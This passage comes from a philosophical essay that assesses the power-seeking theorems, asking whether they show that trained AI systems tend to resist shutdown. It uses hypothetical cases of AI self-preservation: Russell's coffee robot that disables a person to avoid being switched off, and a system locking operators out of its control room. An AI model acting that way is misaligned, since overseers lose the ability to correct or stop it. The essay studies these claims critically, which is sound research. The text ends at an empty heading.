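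Schelling's model does better here because it matches real cities in a further detail. Sugden notes that the boundaries between the groups shift over time while the segregation remains, both on the board and in American cities. The theorems would have a comparable match if systems resisted shutdown more often when it closed off more outcomes they could otherwise bring about. That finding would make imitation of robot stories a much less convincing explanation.

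Prediction requires no observations of R, so it was the only one of the three patterns that anyone could use in 2021. It does require F to operate in trained systems. If F does, we may conclude that avoiding shutdown is a regularity among those systems, which is close to the tendency claim. The prediction claim is about a single system, so it needs a further argument.

### Models that come before the evidence

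Sugden (2011), in *Explanations in search of observations*, defends building an explanation before finding anything to explain. He examines three models from evolutionary game theory, one in economics and two in biology. Modellers who work this way create a credible world, find a regularity in it, and suggest that something similar may occur somewhere in the real world, usually without giving much idea where. Sugden thinks this can be valuable if we regard modelling as a continuing process of discovery and not as a way of demonstrating facts.

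"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" fits the description of a credible world well, and an example from biology suggests what we can expect from such a model. When biologists modelled contests between animals, they found that a population could settle into a paradoxical rule under which the animal with the advantage backs down. Sugden reports in his 2009 paper that one of them, John Maynard Smith, later learned of a few apparent cases in nature. Maynard Smith took their rarity as evidence that such rules are possible but unlikely. The model gave biologists a good reason to look for the rule, but they had to observe animals to learn how rare it was.

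### Could the theorems' world be real?

A credible model needn't match any particular situation. Sugden observes that a novelist may call her hero Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich, when the plot requires only a middle-aged Englishman. Similarly, we can't object to the eight-state environment merely because no building has that layout. But the assumptions have to fit together and fit what we know about how things happen in the real world.

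We can easily imagine Schelling's residents following their rule, because they only have to look around and move if they are badly outnumbered. The optimal agent of the 2021 theorems has to find the best of all available policies, however large the environment, and nobody has found such an agent outside small, well-defined problems. The agents in the 2022 paper are more believable, because Turner and Tadepalli allow choices that are only more likely to favour better outcomes. Some existing systems choose partly by outcomes, such as chess programs that compare the positions their moves lead to. The 2022 paper's assumption is credible for some trained systems, though not for every system that learned from reward.

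The 2021 theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues accept that this is false of most real-world tasks. It is true of chess, so a world with full information could be real, but the assumption affects the result. Suppose Pac-Man faces two identical corridors, one leading to the ghost and the other to the fruit, and can't tell which is which. Under all six assignments he has no reason to prefer either corridor, so he dies half the time, and the two-to-one majority for survival disappears. The majority returns if he can hear the ghost. A trained system working on a company's computers may likewise not know which of its actions would lead someone to switch it off.

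Attaching rewards to states is restrictive because an agent with such a goal cares only about where it is, not how it got there. People often care about both. A manager wants the accounts finished, but she also wants her assistant to ask before moving money. We can represent her wishes by adding "asked first" to the description of each state, but then the goals counted in the theorems include rearranged ones that give the highest reward for moving the money without asking. Tarsney's complaint that the theorems assume a rather specific kind of goal therefore applies even where we can express other goals in the required form.

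The least credible assumption is that every rearrangement of the rewards is equally plausible. Suppose a developer gives a cleaning robot 10 for a tidy room, 0 for an untidy room and −5 for a broken vase. There are six ways to assign those numbers, and in four of them the highest reward goes to the untidy room or the broken vase. It is easy to believe that one developer might enter the numbers in the wrong order, but a world in which two-thirds of developers rewarded their robots most for making a mess or breaking things would not be credible.

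Turner and colleagues write that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions, but they immediately add that we do have prior information. On Sugden's account, this concession rules out the equal count, because he defines credibility by what we know, or think we know, about how the world works. The equal count is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about developers, so it can't make a model world that includes them credible.

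Defenders could say that the relevant goals are the ones systems learn, which may differ from what developers intended. This is a better reply, since learned goals can be strange. But mistakes in training probably have causes too, as the CoinRun agent's did, so we have no reason to expect them to be spread evenly.

The assumptions also fit together poorly. Sugden objects to models that make people brilliantly rational in one respect and crude in another without good reason, which he compares to a novelist making someone act out of character. In the 2021 world, the agents never make a mistake, but their goals are effectively random. We can partly defend this combination, because building a capable agent and giving it the right goal are different skills, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the second is hard. But when people find a task hard, their failures usually land near the target rather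 than at random.

The rewards for items in Montezuma's Revenge are much more credible, since a designer might have made a sword worth more than a key, or the reverse. But they guarantee a much smaller majority than separate values for every screen do, so in this case making the alternatives more credible leaves far fewer of them to count.

### Is credibility only a feeling?

Someone may find the theorems' world credible only because they have read a lot of science fiction or decision theory. Reiss makes this kind of objection to Sugden. He says that what economists find credible depends on their upbringing, education and the theories they already like, none of which has any essential connection with whether a model explains anything.

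Sugden accepts much of this. He says credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to explain something. The basic idea in his account is that the model must be similar to the world, and credibility is one important way to judge similarity. He also agrees that such judgements are partly subjective. Suppose economist A thinks people usually choose rationally, while economist B thinks they rely on rough habits and are prone to bias. A model with rational agents that reproduces a known pattern will impress A more than B, and no rule of logic will settle who is right. But everyone judges similarity in everyday life, and Sugden sees no reason to expect science to do without such judgements. In his view, a group of researchers earns authority by discovering regularities that are unexpected but predictable, not by following philosophers' rules.

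Turner has held both A's view and B's. His proofs stayed the same, but once he stopped believing that trained agents maximise reward, he thought they were less like the agents in the model. LeCun and Omohundro disagree in much the same way about what an intelligent machine would be like.

Sugden's reply is convincing as a defence of induction, but it supports the theorems less than it supports Schelling's model. Most readers have at some time felt out of place in a group, so they can check Schelling's residents against their own experience. Nobody has experienced being an optimal agent or living among many highly capable AI systems, and researchers in 2021 had no record of successful predictions about shutdown in such systems. A reader's sense that the theorems' world is plausible, or absurd, should therefore count for less than the same sense about Schelling's checkerboard city.

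In *If No Capacities then No Credible Worlds. But Can Models Reveal Capacities?* (2009), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright rejects this kind of inference even for economics. She calls it "a bad bet" because the conclusions of economic models plainly depend on their unrealistic assumptions.

### From credibility to the four claims

Several philosophers think Schelling offered only a possible explanation of segregation. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, replies that anyone offering even a possible explanation must claim more than that it is logically consistent. Schelling must at least have meant that his account may be true of real cities and is worth investigating.

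The possibility claim passes this stricter test. We can imagine a competent agent with an ordinary task whose developer didn't think about what it should do if someone wanted to stop it. Nothing we know about AI development makes this far-fetched, and the agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off without having a drive for power. Since the claim is only that this can happen, one believable case is enough, and we don't need to assume that goals are evenly spread.

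The account gives much weaker support to the mechanism claim, which concerns what happens during training. The 2021 world contains no training. The closest we have to a credible world with training is Turner and Tadepalli's informal story about an algorithm that can find a sword in another room. In that story, training strengthens the algorithm's tendency to leave the first room because the sword is valuable, not because there are many things outside. The number of things outside matters only when we compare the different values a designer might have chosen. We therefore have a reason to investigate whether the number of outcomes itself influences training, but the story doesn't show that it does.

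The tendency claim depends on the even spread of goals, so it fails the test of credibility. People who cite the theorems in support of it should also avoid a response to this criticism that Sugden regards as bad faith. He describes theorists who present a model as an explanation, call it a mere "proof of concept" when a well-informed audience objects, and return to the original claim in front of the next audience. Turner and colleagues don't do this, because they state in the same paragraph that their results apply only to optimal policies and that they expect the main conclusions to generalise. But someone does do it if they use the theorems to argue that most AI systems will resist shutdown, and answer questions about training by saying that the theorems are only about optimal policies. It would be more honest to defend the theorems as pure theory. Sugden thinks that exploring the logic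 of a concept can be worthwhile without reference to observed facts, and the formal definition of POWER may be valuable in this way.

To assess the prediction claim, we can return to Sugden's question of whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like that of Schelling's board. The answer isn't obvious for a city, but an AI system that a company trains next year will obviously have much more in common with the systems it trained this year than with an agent in an eight-state environment, since it will probably share their methods, much of their data and many of their tasks. Anyone who wants to know whether the new system will let its operators switch it off should begin with how those earlier systems behaved.

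## What may we conclude if the theorems isolate a real mechanism?

An astronomer working out how the sun's gravity holds a planet in its orbit can assume that there are no other planets. This is false of our solar system, but it lets her see what the sun contributes. On the isolation account, the power-seeking theorems could be useful in the same way, even to someone who finds the world they describe implausible as a whole.

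In *MISSing the World*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki (2009) compares this kind of modelling to a laboratory experiment. An experimenter uses equipment to keep out disturbances, while a theorist assumes that they are absent or constant. Mäki calls such assumptions "strategic falsehoods". The model stands in for the real thing, and we can learn from it if the two are alike in the respect that interests us. Schelling's checkerboard looks nothing like a city, but that doesn't matter if mild preferences separate people in real housing markets the way they separate the coins.

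Sugden objected that many models contain features no real place has, so modellers can't have made them just by removing things. Mäki replies that isolation is what the finished model achieves, however the modeller built it. On his reading, economists who assume perfect information are leaving out the work of searching for information, even though they seem to be giving people a superhuman ability. We can read the optimal agent of the 2021 theorems similarly. No real agent could always find the best policy, but by assuming one that can, Turner and colleagues leave out exploration and error, which would obscure how the layout of the environment affects the agent's choice.

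### Removing a disturbance or producing the result

Galileo rolled balls down a slope he had made as smooth as possible. Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, argues that criticising economists for unrealistic assumptions can be like criticising Galileo for his smooth slope. But she adds that other unrealistic assumptions can be totally misleading, and that economists may find these hard to avoid.

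Suppose an economist wants to know whether higher wages reduce employment. If she assumes that the weather never changes, she removes a disturbance. But she might also assume, to keep the mathematics simple, that every firm has a fixed sum to spend on wages. A firm with £1,000 a day can then employ 100 people at £10 each or 80 people at £12.50. When wages rise in her model, employment has to fall because she fixed the sum. Cartwright calls this problem over-constraint.

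We can often tell the two kinds of assumption apart by relaxing them. If we let the weather vary, wages still have the same effect, though it is harder to measure, but if we let firms spend more on wages, the effect may disappear.

### More outcomes, more chances

A mechanism has to make a difference to what agents do. The obvious candidate in the theorems is that the more outcomes an action leads to, the more objectives favour it, but that is a fact about the number of objectives. To find a mechanism, we can change the number of outcomes an action leads to and see which agents choose differently.

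Suppose death is worth 5 to Pac-Man and both fruits are worth less, so he goes left and dies. If we add a pear on the right, he goes right if it is worth 10 but still goes left if it is worth 3. Now suppose there are many Pac-Men, and for each one we draw the value of every ending separately at random. A third of them prefer death when there are two fruits and a quarter do when there are three, so the pear changes the choice of one Pac-Man in twelve.

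If an action leads to more outcomes, each agent has more chances to find one it values above death, but only if agents value those outcomes differently. In the same way, you are more likely to find shoes that fit in a large shop than in a small one, but a thousand pairs in a single size are no more likely to fit you than one pair in that size.

This may seem far from power-seeking. Cartwright's *Models: Parables v Fables* (2010) explains why it can be hard to say what a model teaches. A fable usually comes with its moral, but most well-known parables need an interpretation from outside, and she thinks models are generally more like parables. So we have to decide how abstractly to describe what happened in the model.

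We could conclude from Pac-Man's choice that agents avoid ghosts, that they avoid shutdown, that they seek power, or that they favour actions with more separately valued outcomes. Thorstad's Dreamland example, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of sheep-counting states, helps us choose among these conclusions. If agents valued those states as differently from one another as they value the fruits, most objectives would favour Dreamland, and the agents would spend for ever doing something harmless. "Agents favour actions with more separately valued outcomes" describes both cases, while "agents avoid shutdown" and "agents seek power" are accurate only when avoiding shutdown or seeking power leads to the larger set of outcomes.

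### What the theorems leave out

The theorems make assumptions that leave out several other influences on what a trained system does. The table sorts these assumptions by Cartwright's distinction.

| Influence | Assumption that leaves it out | What the assumption does |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The agent already knows every outcome and how to reach it | Mostly removes a disturbance |
| Other agents | Nobody responds to what the agent does | Removes a disturbance, but also removes the people who could lose control |
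| The learner's own biases | Every permuted goal counts equally | Helps to produce the result |
| Pretraining | Every permuted goal counts equally | Helps to produce the result |
| Designers' choices | Every permuted goal counts equally | Helps to produce the result |

Poor exploration is like friction. It reduces the number of outcomes that count, but it doesn't change why the number matters. If Pac-Man has found only two of nine fruits, the other seven can't attract him, but two still give him more chances than one would. In the extreme case, an algorithm finds nothing outside the first room, as happened with DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, and the mechanism has no effect.

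We can treat other agents in much the same way if we only want to understand the effect of having more outcomes. Suppose a robot's owner locks every cupboard whenever the robot enters the workshop. The workshop then offers fewer outcomes than we would count from the floor plan, and we should use the smaller number. The theorems leave out how the owner will respond, so someone applying them has to find out.

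The theorems also assume that one set of options contains an exact copy of another. Cartwright, in *The Limits of Exact Science, from Economics to Physics*, argues that we can expect exact order only where we can fit our models. The copy condition limits where the proofs apply, but the mechanism could operate elsewhere too, because the larger shoe shop can give you a better chance without stocking a copy of everything in the smaller one.

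### Does equal counting remove a bias?

The last three rows of the table all depend on counting the permuted goals equally. At first, this seems to be another idealization like a frictionless slope. If some goals are more likely than others, an agent may prefer shutdown for reasons unrelated to how many alternatives it has. Equal counting removes that bias.

But when Galileo reduced the friction, he still had a ball and gravity. If we take away the designers' choices, the pretraining and the learner's biases, we have no goals left to count. The theorems need another source of goals, and they use equal counting, which amounts to a lottery in which every rearrangement of the rewards has one ticket. Developers and gradient descent don't produce goals this way.

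Someone could defend the lottery by pointing out that scientists randomise too. The philosopher Lorenzo Casini notes in *Not-so-minimal Models* that experimenters can do this when they don't know how other factors interact with the one they are testing. If we spread goals evenly over outcomes, any remaining majority must come from the layout of the environment, which seems to be what we wanted to isolate.

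This defence is right about the model, since the majority does come from the layout, given the lottery. But a medical trial uses chance to decide which real patients get the drug. Here, the drug corresponds to having more reachable outcomes, and the patients correspond to the agents, which the lottery creates by supplying their goals. A closer equivalent of the trial would take agents with the goals that training gives them and vary how many outcomes they could reach.

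In setting out a sceptical argument by the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, Casini also describes a condition for isolating a factor in a model. The modeller may idealise the other factors, but not the one that is supposed to do the explaining. Equal counting fails this condition because it idealises the spread of goals, which is part of the explanation. If every Pac-Man liked cherries best, for example, adding a hundred other fruits would not change any of their choices.

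The mechanism doesn't depend on equal chances, however. If n is again the number of goals that favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown, and w is the bias of training towards the shutdown-favouring ones, the odds that a trained system prefers to carry on are n to w. Doubling the number of alternatives doubles n, and so doubles those odds, however large w is, provided that w stays the same. We can therefore replace the assumption of equal chances with a weaker one, that extra outcomes make it more likely that the system will value one of them most. Thorstad's main objection to the theorems gives us a reason to doubt even this weaker assumption.

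### Helping an old lady across the street

Thorstad imagines an agent in the eight-state environment that shuts itself down because it gives shutdown a value of 3, both states beyond the left doorway 2, both states beyond the right doorway 1, and everything else 0. If we swapped the value of shutdown with that of a state beyond either doorway, the agent would go through that doorway instead. There are 1,680 ways to arrange those eight numbers, and for an agent that maximises average reward, only 321 of them make shutdown the single best choice. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the other arrangements have no effect on it. This is what Thorstad means by calling facts about permutations motivationally inert.

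He then considers what we might infer from the count about similar agents. On the reading he finds most natural, the agent is lucky to favour shutdown, because it could easily have ended up with any of the other arrangements. If we had designed it a little differently, or trained it in a slightly different environment, it would probably have resisted, so we should expect many similar agents to resist.

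Thorstad tests this reasoning on his own strong preference for helping an old lady over robbing her. Someone might say that he could easily have had the opposite preference with different parents, genes and upbringing. He replies that some people may have had such values, but that it is more than luck that he isn't one of them.

Once Thorstad adds blackmail and murder to the list, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them make a crime the most attractive choice. By this count, the chance that he helps falls from one in two to one in four, though nothing about him has changed.

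Suppose that one person in a thousand would rather rob the old lady than help her. If we added blackmail and murder as options, and each had its own separate chance of appealing to someone, about three people in a thousand would prefer a crime. Thorstad's example suggests that the figure would hardly change, presumably because whatever puts people off robbery also puts them off blackmail and murder. There are three times as many criminal options, but each is only about a third as likely to be someone's favourite, so w rises as fast as n and the odds stay about the same.

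Thorstad thinks a highly intelligent AI system would not need anything close to perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. He offers a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o as evidence that systems already learn moral distinctions. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave the right moral reasons. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it ran a laboratory, but it does count against the idea that training sets a system's values at random.

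The comparison with crime depends on what the alternatives to shutdown are. Thorstad says his point applies particularly when we interpret them as grievous harms to humanity. But for most systems, the alternatives include finishing a report, testing a program and answering the next customer. Developers train systems to value such outcomes, or at least to act as if they did. An agent could easily have had values that favoured one of them over shutdown, so Thorstad's objection is much stronger against a tendency to disempower people than against a tendency to keep working.

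### Training and the finished agent

Defenders of the theorems could reply that permutations were never supposed to affect an agent after training. The permuted goals might instead help to explain how often training produces agents that resist shutdown. Similarly, we mention both sides of a coin when we explain why heads comes up half the time, even though the possibility of tails has no effect on a coin that has already landed heads.

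This answers the charge of inertness, but it makes Thorstad's other point more important. A coin's two sides explain the frequency of heads because a toss can easily produce either. To use the permuted goals in the same way, we need to know that training can produce them and how likely it is to produce each one. We can't learn this from a model that leaves out training.

One of Thorstad's examples of training going wrong resembles the CoinRun case. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys as a goal too. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The mistake is understandable rather than random, because collecting keys had accompanied success in training.

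Retargetability concerns training only by comparing runs with different reward functions. The rewards a developer could have used instead have no influence on any single run, so we still need to explain how the number of outcomes could affect what a system learns.

It could do so if one system practises many different tasks. Suppose a robot faces a blue door with nine rooms behind it and a red door with one. In each task, the developer hides a parcel in one of the ten rooms, chosen at random. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it picks the door that leads to the parcel, and 0 otherwise. At first it picks each door half the time, so its average reward is

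½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5.

Going through the blue door earns 0.9 on average, 0.4 above the overall average of 0.5, while going through the red door earns 0.1, 0.4 below it. Since simple reinforcement learning strengthens actions that earn more than average, the robot will learn to choose the blue door. It learns this because more rooms lie behind that door, and the developer really used every reward function involved.

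The effect disappears if the developer hides the parcel behind the red door half the time. If she instead tells the robot where the parcel is before it chooses, the robot can learn to go wherever she says. It will still use the blue door in nine tasks out of ten, but it needn't have any general preference for that door. So this version of the mechanism works best when a system has to act before it knows what it will need. An assistant that sets up a project before the client has decided what she wants is in that position and might well learn to keep several options open.

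Another of Thorstad's examples shows how easily training can fail to teach a system to keep its options open. An agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop them down as quickly as possible. When researchers put it in new environments, it cut down the forest. Saving some trees would have left it more to harvest later, but it had never run out of trees in training, so it had never lost reward by chopping too fast. Keeping options open affects what a system learns only if losing them reduces its reward during training.

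### How could we detect the mechanism?

A system may resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to the number of outcomes available to it. Omohundro's chess robot would have just as good a reason to stay on if playing chess were the only thing it could ever do. To test for the mechanism, we would have to vary the number of available outcomes and keep the rest of the training as similar as possible.

When n is 99 and w is 1,000, only about 9 per cent of trained systems prefer to carry on. The table shows what we should expect if developers then double the number of things the systems could do by staying on. It compares the case in which extra outcomes bring extra chances with the case in which they are like the extra crimes.

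| Case | n | w | Systems that prefer to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Twice the outcomes, with extra chances | 198 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Twice the outcomes, no extra chances | 198 | 2,000 | 9% |

In all three cases, a large majority of systems accept shutdown, so if we looked only at what most systems do, we would miss the mechanism even where it was present. Similarly, a magnet can hold a steel ball still on a slope while gravity pulls on it. We would learn more by adding outcomes and seeing whether anything changed, just as we could steepen the slope to see whether the ball moved.

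The change in resistance should also depend on how the systems treat the new outcomes. If they treat a hundred new rooms as interchangeable, adding them should make little difference. If resistance still rose just as much, we should look for another explanation, such as a learned association between large buildings and long tasks.

Even a clear result would tell us only about that kind of training. Physicists can rely on gravity to make the same contribution in new situations, and they know how to combine it with other forces. Cartwright calls such a stable power a capacity, and she thinks that showing a factor has one takes a great deal of highly varied, independent evidence. To show that the number of outcomes has a capacity, we would need to find its effect in games, language systems and systems that carry out long tasks, and with different training methods.

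### What isolation supports

The isolation account supports the possibility claim well. Mäki thinks that Schelling's model explains how segregation could have come about, without establishing why it came about in any real city. The theorems do the same for option-keeping. An agent that chooses by outcomes may change its choice when another outcome becomes available, even if it has no drive for power. A single example, such as Pac-Man switching to a pear, establishes this without equal counting.

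On the mechanism claim, the account gives us a hypothesis we could test, but not yet a good reason to accept it. Mäki distinguishes a mechanism that is conceivable, given what we believe about the world in general, from one that is plausible, meaning likely to be at work in the cases we care about. He says we need information about specific cases to establish plausibility. The robot with the parcels makes it conceivable that the number of outcomes affects training. Whether this is plausible for current systems depends on whether their training rewards them for keeping options open, and whether extra outcomes bring extra chances.

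Isolating a mechanism doesn't support the tendency claim, because what most training runs produce depends on all the influences, including those the theorems leave out. We could infer a tendency from the mechanism if we knew that the omitted influences were weak or roughly cancelled out. But pretraining and developers' choices are among the strongest influences on what a system does, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

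Isolating a real mechanism doesn't establish the prediction claim either. Mäki separates inferring that a mechanism in a model is also at work in the world from predicting what will result from it. The result is also more fragile in the world than in the model, because we can't keep out every disturbance. If researchers did find the mechanism in training, though, they could make a more limited forecast. Suppose a company plans to train its next assistant to use fifty tools instead of five, in tasks where the assistant often doesn't know at the start which tools it will need. The company could expect the new assistant to have more reason to avoid shutdown than the old one, but it wouldn't know whether either would resist.

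## What may we conclude if the theorems are minimal models?

On the credible-worlds and isolation accounts, a model must resemble the world in some respect before we can learn from it. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff thinks we can learn from a model without such a resemblance if it shows that something we thought impossible is possible. The power-seeking theorems look like a good case for his account, because their critics seemed to think that a machine could not seek power without a human-like drive.

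### Two meanings of "minimal model"

Philosophers use the term "minimal model" in two ways. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use it for a model that explains why very different systems behave alike, by showing that their differences don't matter. They discuss the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. In seals and sparrows alike, if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, and males become more common.

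To use the power-seeking theorems in this way, we would have to show that the differences between trained systems and the model don't affect whether an agent avoids shutdown. But some of these differences do. Subtracting 5 from every reward can make shutdown the best choice, and a network that starts with a strong tendency to shut down may keep that tendency under most assignments of reward.

Grüne-Yanoff uses "minimal model" differently. In the definition that Casini quotes, a minimal model lacks "any similarity, isomorphism or resemblance relation to the world", where isomorphism means having the same structure. Natural laws don't constrain the model, and it doesn't isolate any real factor.

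### Learning that something is possible

Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013) that we learn from a model when it justifies changing our confidence in a hypothesis about the world. Before Schelling's checkerboard model, many people were confident that segregation required racist preferences. The model gave them a reason to be less confident, although nobody had shown that the board resembled a city.

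A single example of segregation without racism refutes the belief that segregation never occurs without racism, because that belief allows no exceptions. The example doesn't show how often segregation has some other cause.

Philosophers call an account of how something could come about a *how-possibly explanation*. Another of Grüne-Yanoff's examples is the biologist Robert Trivers's 1971 model of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish that could easily eat the cleaners. The model showed that natural selection could favour sparing the cleaners under certain conditions, for instance if a large fish could find the same cleaner again. Trivers hadn't established that all these conditions held, but marine biologists now knew which conditions to look for.

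Grüne-Yanoff accepts that we learn nothing from a minimal model if everybody already believed in the possibility it presents. To find out what we could learn from the theorems, we therefore need to know who denied the possibility they present.

### Did anybody think it was impossible?

The relevant hypothesis is that an AI system won't seek power unless someone builds in a human-like drive. Turner and colleagues mention the suspicion that worries about power-seeking come from treating AI systems as if they were human, and answer that their result comes "not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries" in the environment. They cite four texts for the suspicion, but most make a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

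LeCun and Zador's article in Scientific American comes closest. They say that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world, but their argument from evolution leaves open whether a system could protect itself for some other reason. They also call it "unlikely", not impossible, that we will end up under the control of machines by accident.

LeCun conceded more when other researchers challenged the article online, in the exchange collected as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He said he understood how self-preservation could become a means to another goal, but thought this would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". The stronger view, that machines would have no reason at all to preserve themselves, appears there only in a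 magazine quotation in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a critic of LeCun, attributes it to him.

The psychologist Steven Pinker says in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020) that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. He had written in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that no law makes intelligent agents turn into conquerors. The theorems don't contradict this, since two of the six Pac-Man assignments favour dying.

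Mitchell (2021) describes fallacies that make researchers overconfident about progress in AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. In a talk with the same title, summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she includes the mistake of describing intelligence "purely", without considering the limitations, biases, strategies or goals of a particular kind of agent. That is a good reason to be wary of modelling agents as optimal, but she doesn't claim that self-protection requires a built-in drive.

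A clearer statement of the strong hypothesis appeared later in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told its writer that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it needs to survive. The essay rejects this, drawing on the *enactive approach*, which traces thinking to the way living things keep themselves going. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who helped develop the approach, says that an AI would care about surviving only if it had something like a body it had to maintain. The essay concludes that self-preservation can't be a subgoal and has to be the core goal.

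Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Pac-Man avoids the ghost under four of the six assignments without caring about anything. If a system locks its operators out of the control room so that it can finish a report, they have lost control of it whether or not it minds being switched off. The model therefore counts against the hypothesis about behaviour but does not bear on the one about caring.

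### A robot fetching coffee

One example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, and Russell gave such an example in the 2019 debate, two years before Turner and colleagues published their paper. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell says the best policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though nobody has given the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

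Suppose the coffee is worth 10. The table shows the robot's expected reward in four versions of the example.

| Cost of pressing the button | Risk of shutdown | Don't press | Press | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9.99 | 10 | Press |
| Coffee arrives one step later, with γ = 0.99 | 0.1% | 9.99 | 9.9 | Don't press |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.1% | 9.99 | 9 | Don't press |
| Penalty of 1 | 20% | 8 | 9 | Press |

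Russell's "however small" is therefore true only if pressing the button carries no penalty. LeCun's answer, that developers could avoid the problem by adding simple terms to the objective, works in the third row but fails in the fourth, where the penalty is too small relative to the risk.

The first row of the table is enough to refute the impossibility hypothesis for an ideal agent. It also includes a person who loses out, which the theorems do not. Anyone who had already accepted this example, or Omohundro's chess robot, learned nothing more from the 2021 proofs about whether power-seeking is possible. The theorems could still have changed the mind of someone who hadn't seen either example, but the first row could have done the same.

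### "Never" and "only for odd goals"

LeCun and Zador could accept Russell's example and still say that such behaviour is best only for odd goals. Zador compared the coffee robot that kills people to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a correct but unnatural solution. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy were close to "a set of measure 0", meaning a set that a random draw has zero probability of landing in.

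Russell's robot has only one goal, so the example can't show whether that goal is unusual. The theorems can address this because they compare a goal with its rearrangements. Under the conditions of Corollary 6.14, the rearrangements that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour avoiding it. So if a goal is unusual only when it is in the minority by this count, avoiding shutdown isn't limited to unusual goals.

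This doesn't refute Zador's guess, which was about killing everyone. He pointed out that an all-powerful robot could instead put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something we want to avoid. That is a fair reply, but we can't infer from the theorems whether the robot would kill everyone or shield its switch.

LeCun compared building a machine without safeguards to building a car without brakes, so by an odd goal he meant one that competent people wouldn't give a machine. The count refutes him only if rearranged goals, such as one that rewards the coffee robot for disabling people, are as likely as the originals.

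Russell had a better reply that didn't rely on counting. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook once maximised clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said it stopped because the objective had been wrong. So a competent company had given a powerful system a bad goal. LeCun said this was unremarkable, because people notice bad side effects and correct them. The example is better evidence than permutations of the goals developers actually choose. But Facebook's system couldn't resist correction, so the example doesn't show that correction would work on a system that could resist.

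### Can a model teach us anything without a link to the world?

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli (2015) rejects Grüne-Yanoff's account. In *No Learning from Minimal Models*, he argues that we can't learn about real things from a minimal model unless we add information or assumptions about those things. For example, if we know only how coins move on a board, we have learned about coins, but we have to assume something about people to learn about segregation.

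Fumagalli's *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016) also raises a problem with the definition. Someone might say that hardly any model is minimal in the strict sense, because we can almost always find some similarity between a model and its target. If so, the claim that we can learn from minimal models is empty. But if we also count models whose resemblance to the world nobody has yet established, he thinks the claim becomes trivial.

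Grüne-Yanoff does allow one link between the model and the world, which is that the same concepts apply to both. An invented rule for when people move house is still a rule for moving house, even if nobody follows it. But this link can't by itself show that what a model describes is possible. A story about an engine that runs forever without fuel is about an engine, but it doesn't show that such an engine is possible. Grüne-Yanoff can exclude the story because he requires that nothing we know rules the possibility out, and physics rules out the engine. But a reader who knows no physics can't rule it out, and she still hasn't learned from the story that anyone could build one.

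Later replies to Fumagalli separate two kinds of possibility. Something is *epistemically possible* for us if nothing we know rules it out, and *objectively possible* if it really could happen. Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff argue that the dispute about minimal models comes from overlooking this difference, and Grüne-Yanoff and Philippe Verreault-Julien argue similarly in a 2021 paper on how-possibly explanations in economics. Such an explanation has to be consistent with what we know if it is meant to show epistemic possibility, and to show objective possibility we also need reason to believe that its conditions and process could really occur.

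In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, Fumagalli argues that a minimal model can't by itself justify a claim of objective possibility. He accepts that highly idealised models may justify such claims, and he suggests giving up the strictest definitions of a minimal model.

Fumagalli seems right about this, but his demand is easy to meet for the possibility claim, because we can build the counterexample. Schelling's coins only represent people, but a programmer could write the six Pac-Men as real programs in an afternoon, and four of them would avoid the ghost without any drive to survive. Training can produce something similar, as when a chess program that learns only from wins and losses learns to guard its queen, though nobody rewards it for having one.

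The demand is much harder to meet when the claims are about power over people. Russell's robot can disable a person at the press of a button. Perhaps nothing we know rules out a future system with that kind of advantage over humanity, but to show that it could really happen, we would need evidence about what such a system could do and how people could defend themselves. Zador raises this issue when he objects that humans would retaliate.

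LeCun did make one strong claim about necessity, that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". The theorems can't refute it, because their environments contain no humans. Russell replied with the example of climate change, which nobody designed and which many people regard as an existential or near-existential threat. Whether or not the threat is that severe, climate change is the right kind of counterexample, because it is a real case of organisations causing serious harm while pursuing another goal.

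### Whose mind should the theorems change?

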